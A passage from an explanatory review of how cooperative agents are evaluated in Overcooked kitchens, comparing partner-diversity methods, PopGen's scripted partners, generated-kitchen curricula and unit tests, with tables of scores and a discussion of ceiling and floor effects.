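In Counter Circuit, the four diversity methods rank in almost the reverse order with self-play partners as they do with people. COLE ranks first and Hidden-Utility Self-Play last with self-play partners, and the two swap places with people. The ranking with the new partners matches the human one exactly. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a random ordering of four methods would match one time in 24. In Coordination Ring, the new partners are no better than the old human proxy.

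The developers also ranked all seven methods in nine kitchens at each of three population sizes, which gave 27 rankings. Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in 13 of them and Maximum Entropy Population in eight. No other method came first more than twice. Self-play came last in 22.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play has an advantage in this test because it makes many of its training partners in almost the same way as the test makes its partners, by rewarding them for particular events. The test's developers criticize other tests for using partners that resemble the ones some methods trained with. Hidden-Utility Self-Play also came first with people in Counter Circuit, which suggests that the method is good in its own right, but part of its lead in the 27 rankings may come from practising with similar partners.

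A separate test in a football simulator shows that more headroom doesn't always separate diversity methods. Self-play agents had a best-response proximity of 0.20, while Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population, TrajeDi, COLE and Hidden-Utility Self-Play all had between 0.75 and 0.81, with overlapping confidence intervals. All five were well below 1, so a ceiling can't explain their similar scores. With only three seeds, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the tie is better evidence of similar ability than a tie near the cap in Cramped Room.

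### Partners that do only part of the job

An agent that can do the work of a helpless partner may still be unable to coordinate with a specialist. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four scripted partners in a larger kitchen outside the original five. Each partner does only some of the jobs, and the agent has to notice which ones are left undone.

PopGen is a method for making training partners. A language model describes different ways to play, such as only carrying onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. The researchers trained an agent with four of these programs and compared it with agents trained on four other populations. The agent labelled "self-play" trained with a group of separate self-play agents, so it isn't the usual self-play baseline.

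The table gives average rewards over five training runs. These rewards include points for intermediate jobs, so dividing them by the 20 points for each soup doesn't give the number of soups.

| What the partner does | PopGen | Self-play population | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the pot | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Fills the pot and starts it | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
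| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits by the pot, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 63 | 41 | 34 | 86 |

The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents score zero with the two partners that only serve. They had hardly learned to carry onions to the pot, so neither player did it. If the researchers had tested only with the partner that fills and starts the pot, both agents would have looked competent. CoMeDi, by contrast, has the highest score with the partners that serve and the lowest with the partners that cook.

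The scores in the first row suggest a floor effect. The partner that only fills the pot differs from the partner in the second row mainly in not starting the cooking, which takes one action per soup. An agent that learned to start the cooking should be able to score almost as much as the 341 that PopGen's agent earns in the second row. Every method falls about 300 points short, so the small differences in the first row are weak evidence of how the methods would rank if they had learned that action.

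The zeros are real failures, but they may reflect these particular training runs more than the methods. Teiletche and colleagues found that the 20 self-play agents behind the self-play populations spent most of their time on onions when paired with their own copies, and soup deliveries rounded to 0% of their recorded jobs. An agent trained with such partners has had little chance to learn what a good cook does. The Fictitious Co-Play population added earlier snapshots from only four runs, while Strouse and colleagues used 32 runs.

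PopGen's agent also had an advantage because it trained with scripted specialists, and the test partners were scripted specialists too. The researchers never showed the test behaviors to the language model, but such programs are probably closer to the test partners than self-play agents are. Hidden-Utility Self-Play had a similar advantage with *ZSC-Eval*'s partners.

The researchers also report each agent's reward with its worst partner. PopGen averages 31 points on this measure and CoMeDi averages 11. But PopGen's standard deviation is 45, so its lead may depend on a single good run. For example, four runs scoring 11 and one scoring 111 would give the same average and standard deviation. More runs would strengthen the case for PopGen, as would a study with people, which the researchers agree is still needed.

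### Kitchens that the agent has never seen

An agent that does well with many partners in Counter Circuit may still play badly if someone moves the pots. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) train agents only on computer-generated kitchens, then test them on the original five and 32 others. Many of the 32 are rotated, mirrored or narrowed versions of a simple square room.

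The researchers compare ways of choosing the training kitchens automatically, a problem known as curriculum design. The simplest method places the walls, pots and dispensers at random. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) returns to generated kitchens that seem useful for learning, and ACCEL edits such kitchens to make new ones. PAIRED trains a separate designer to make kitchens in which one agent does better than another, so that the kitchens are difficult but not impossible.

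The table shows average scores with an agent's own copy. The last row is for agents that trained directly on the original five kitchens.

| Training kitchens | Original five kitchens | Other 32 kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The original five | 216.8 | |

The methods have over 200 points of room to improve on the original five kitchens, but their scores are close to the minimum. PAIRED is clearly ahead, yet it averages less than one soup per game. PLR and ACCEL each deliver about one soup in 30 games, which is too few to tell which is better. The researchers also report how often a pair delivers at least two soups, to separate purposeful cooking from luck. PAIRED's agents do this in about 15% of games.

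Poor training kitchens are part of the problem. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to solve, and in many others the players had to walk a long way for each soup. Which of the two best methods scores higher also depends on the map. Training on random kitchens led to slightly higher scores than PAIRED in the most spacious test rooms (18 points to 16), but PAIRED scored much higher in medium-sized rooms (32 to 13).

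Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained agents with Jha and colleagues' method, which had outscored specialists in the original kitchens. On the 32 other kitchens, those agents averaged 0.46 points. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned strategies tied to the original maps. This seriously limits the earlier result, although the retrained agents may not be as good as Jha and colleagues' originals.

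To test the PAIRED agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers returned to the original five kitchens. The agents played with 24 partners from a Fictitious Co-Play population and 24 from a Maximum Entropy Population, at three skill levels. The PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than a player that moved at random.

The challenge uses Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy Population to supply test partners but doesn't evaluate them, because building a new population for every generated kitchen would take too much computation. So the results show that unfamiliar kitchens are hard, but not which partner-diversity method works best in them.

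### Testing one situation at a time

An average over normal games can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose that in one game out of 50, a partner leaves plates all over the counters and the agent freezes, losing 200 points. Its average score falls by only four points, a fifth of what one soup is worth. An otherwise identical agent that handles the plates perfectly would score only slightly better on average.

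Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, proposed borrowing unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small part of a program. In Overcooked, a unit test puts an agent in a specific situation, such as a kitchen with an unusual arrangement of objects, and checks whether it does something sensible. In the example with the plates, one agent would always fail the test and the other would always pass.

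The result is easy to interpret, and programmers can use it to find what to fix. But someone has to think of each situation in advance, so an agent could pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought of. The pass rate also doesn't measure how often each situation occurs in real games.

Researchers could also measure the diversity of the training partners instead of the finished agent's score. If greater diversity reliably led to better coordination, they could compare populations this way without running into a score ceiling. To test that link, Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with one to eight different PopGen partners, adding copies so that every agent had eight partners in total. They converted each partner's description into a list of numbers and measured diversity as the average distance between the lists.

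Diversity rose from 0 with one kind of training partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Scores followed a similar pattern, rising 34% when the fourth kind was added. Agents trained with one or two kinds failed completely with at least one test partner, while those trained with three or more did better with their worst partner.

This supports a link between diversity and scores, but a larger population is also more likely to contain a partner similar to one in the test. The measure also describes the text of the partners' descriptions rather than their behavior. In Overcooked, according to a model's review of the games, the partners followed their descriptions only 63% of the time.

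Diversity seems less useful for comparing methods, since the agent that did best in Zhang and colleagues' study with people had the least varied training partners. Diversity may help predict which of two populations made by the same method will be better, but it can't yet replace testing the agents themselves.

### The case for keeping the original kitchens

The original kitchens take little computation to use. Gessler and colleagues trained each agent in them for 10 million steps, but in OvercookedV2 they needed a larger neural network with memory and, for most methods, 30 million steps. Training for the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge takes 400 million steps, and the slowest method takes about 80 hours on one graphics processor. Building *ZSC-Eval*'s partners means training up to 194 candidates and a best response to each, although other researchers can reuse the partners.

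The old kitchens also let researchers relate new results to earlier work. Ruhdorfer and colleagues kept all five for this reason, though they designed their challenge around unfamiliar maps. Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, but running old and new methods together in a familiar kitchen can show whether a baseline is unusually weak.

Some of the original kitchens can still separate some methods if the partners are suitable. In *ZSC-Eval*'s comparison, self-play ranked last with human partners and with all three kinds of artificial partner in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. A researcher who only wants to know whether a diversity method beats self-play may not need a new kitchen.

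Choosing between diversity methods is harder. In Coordination Ring, Maximum Entropy Population ranks first with people and with all three kinds of artificial partner. But in Counter Circuit, Hidden-Utility Self-Play ranks first with people and ZSC-Eval's partners, Maximum Entropy Population with the human proxy, and COLE with the self-play agents.
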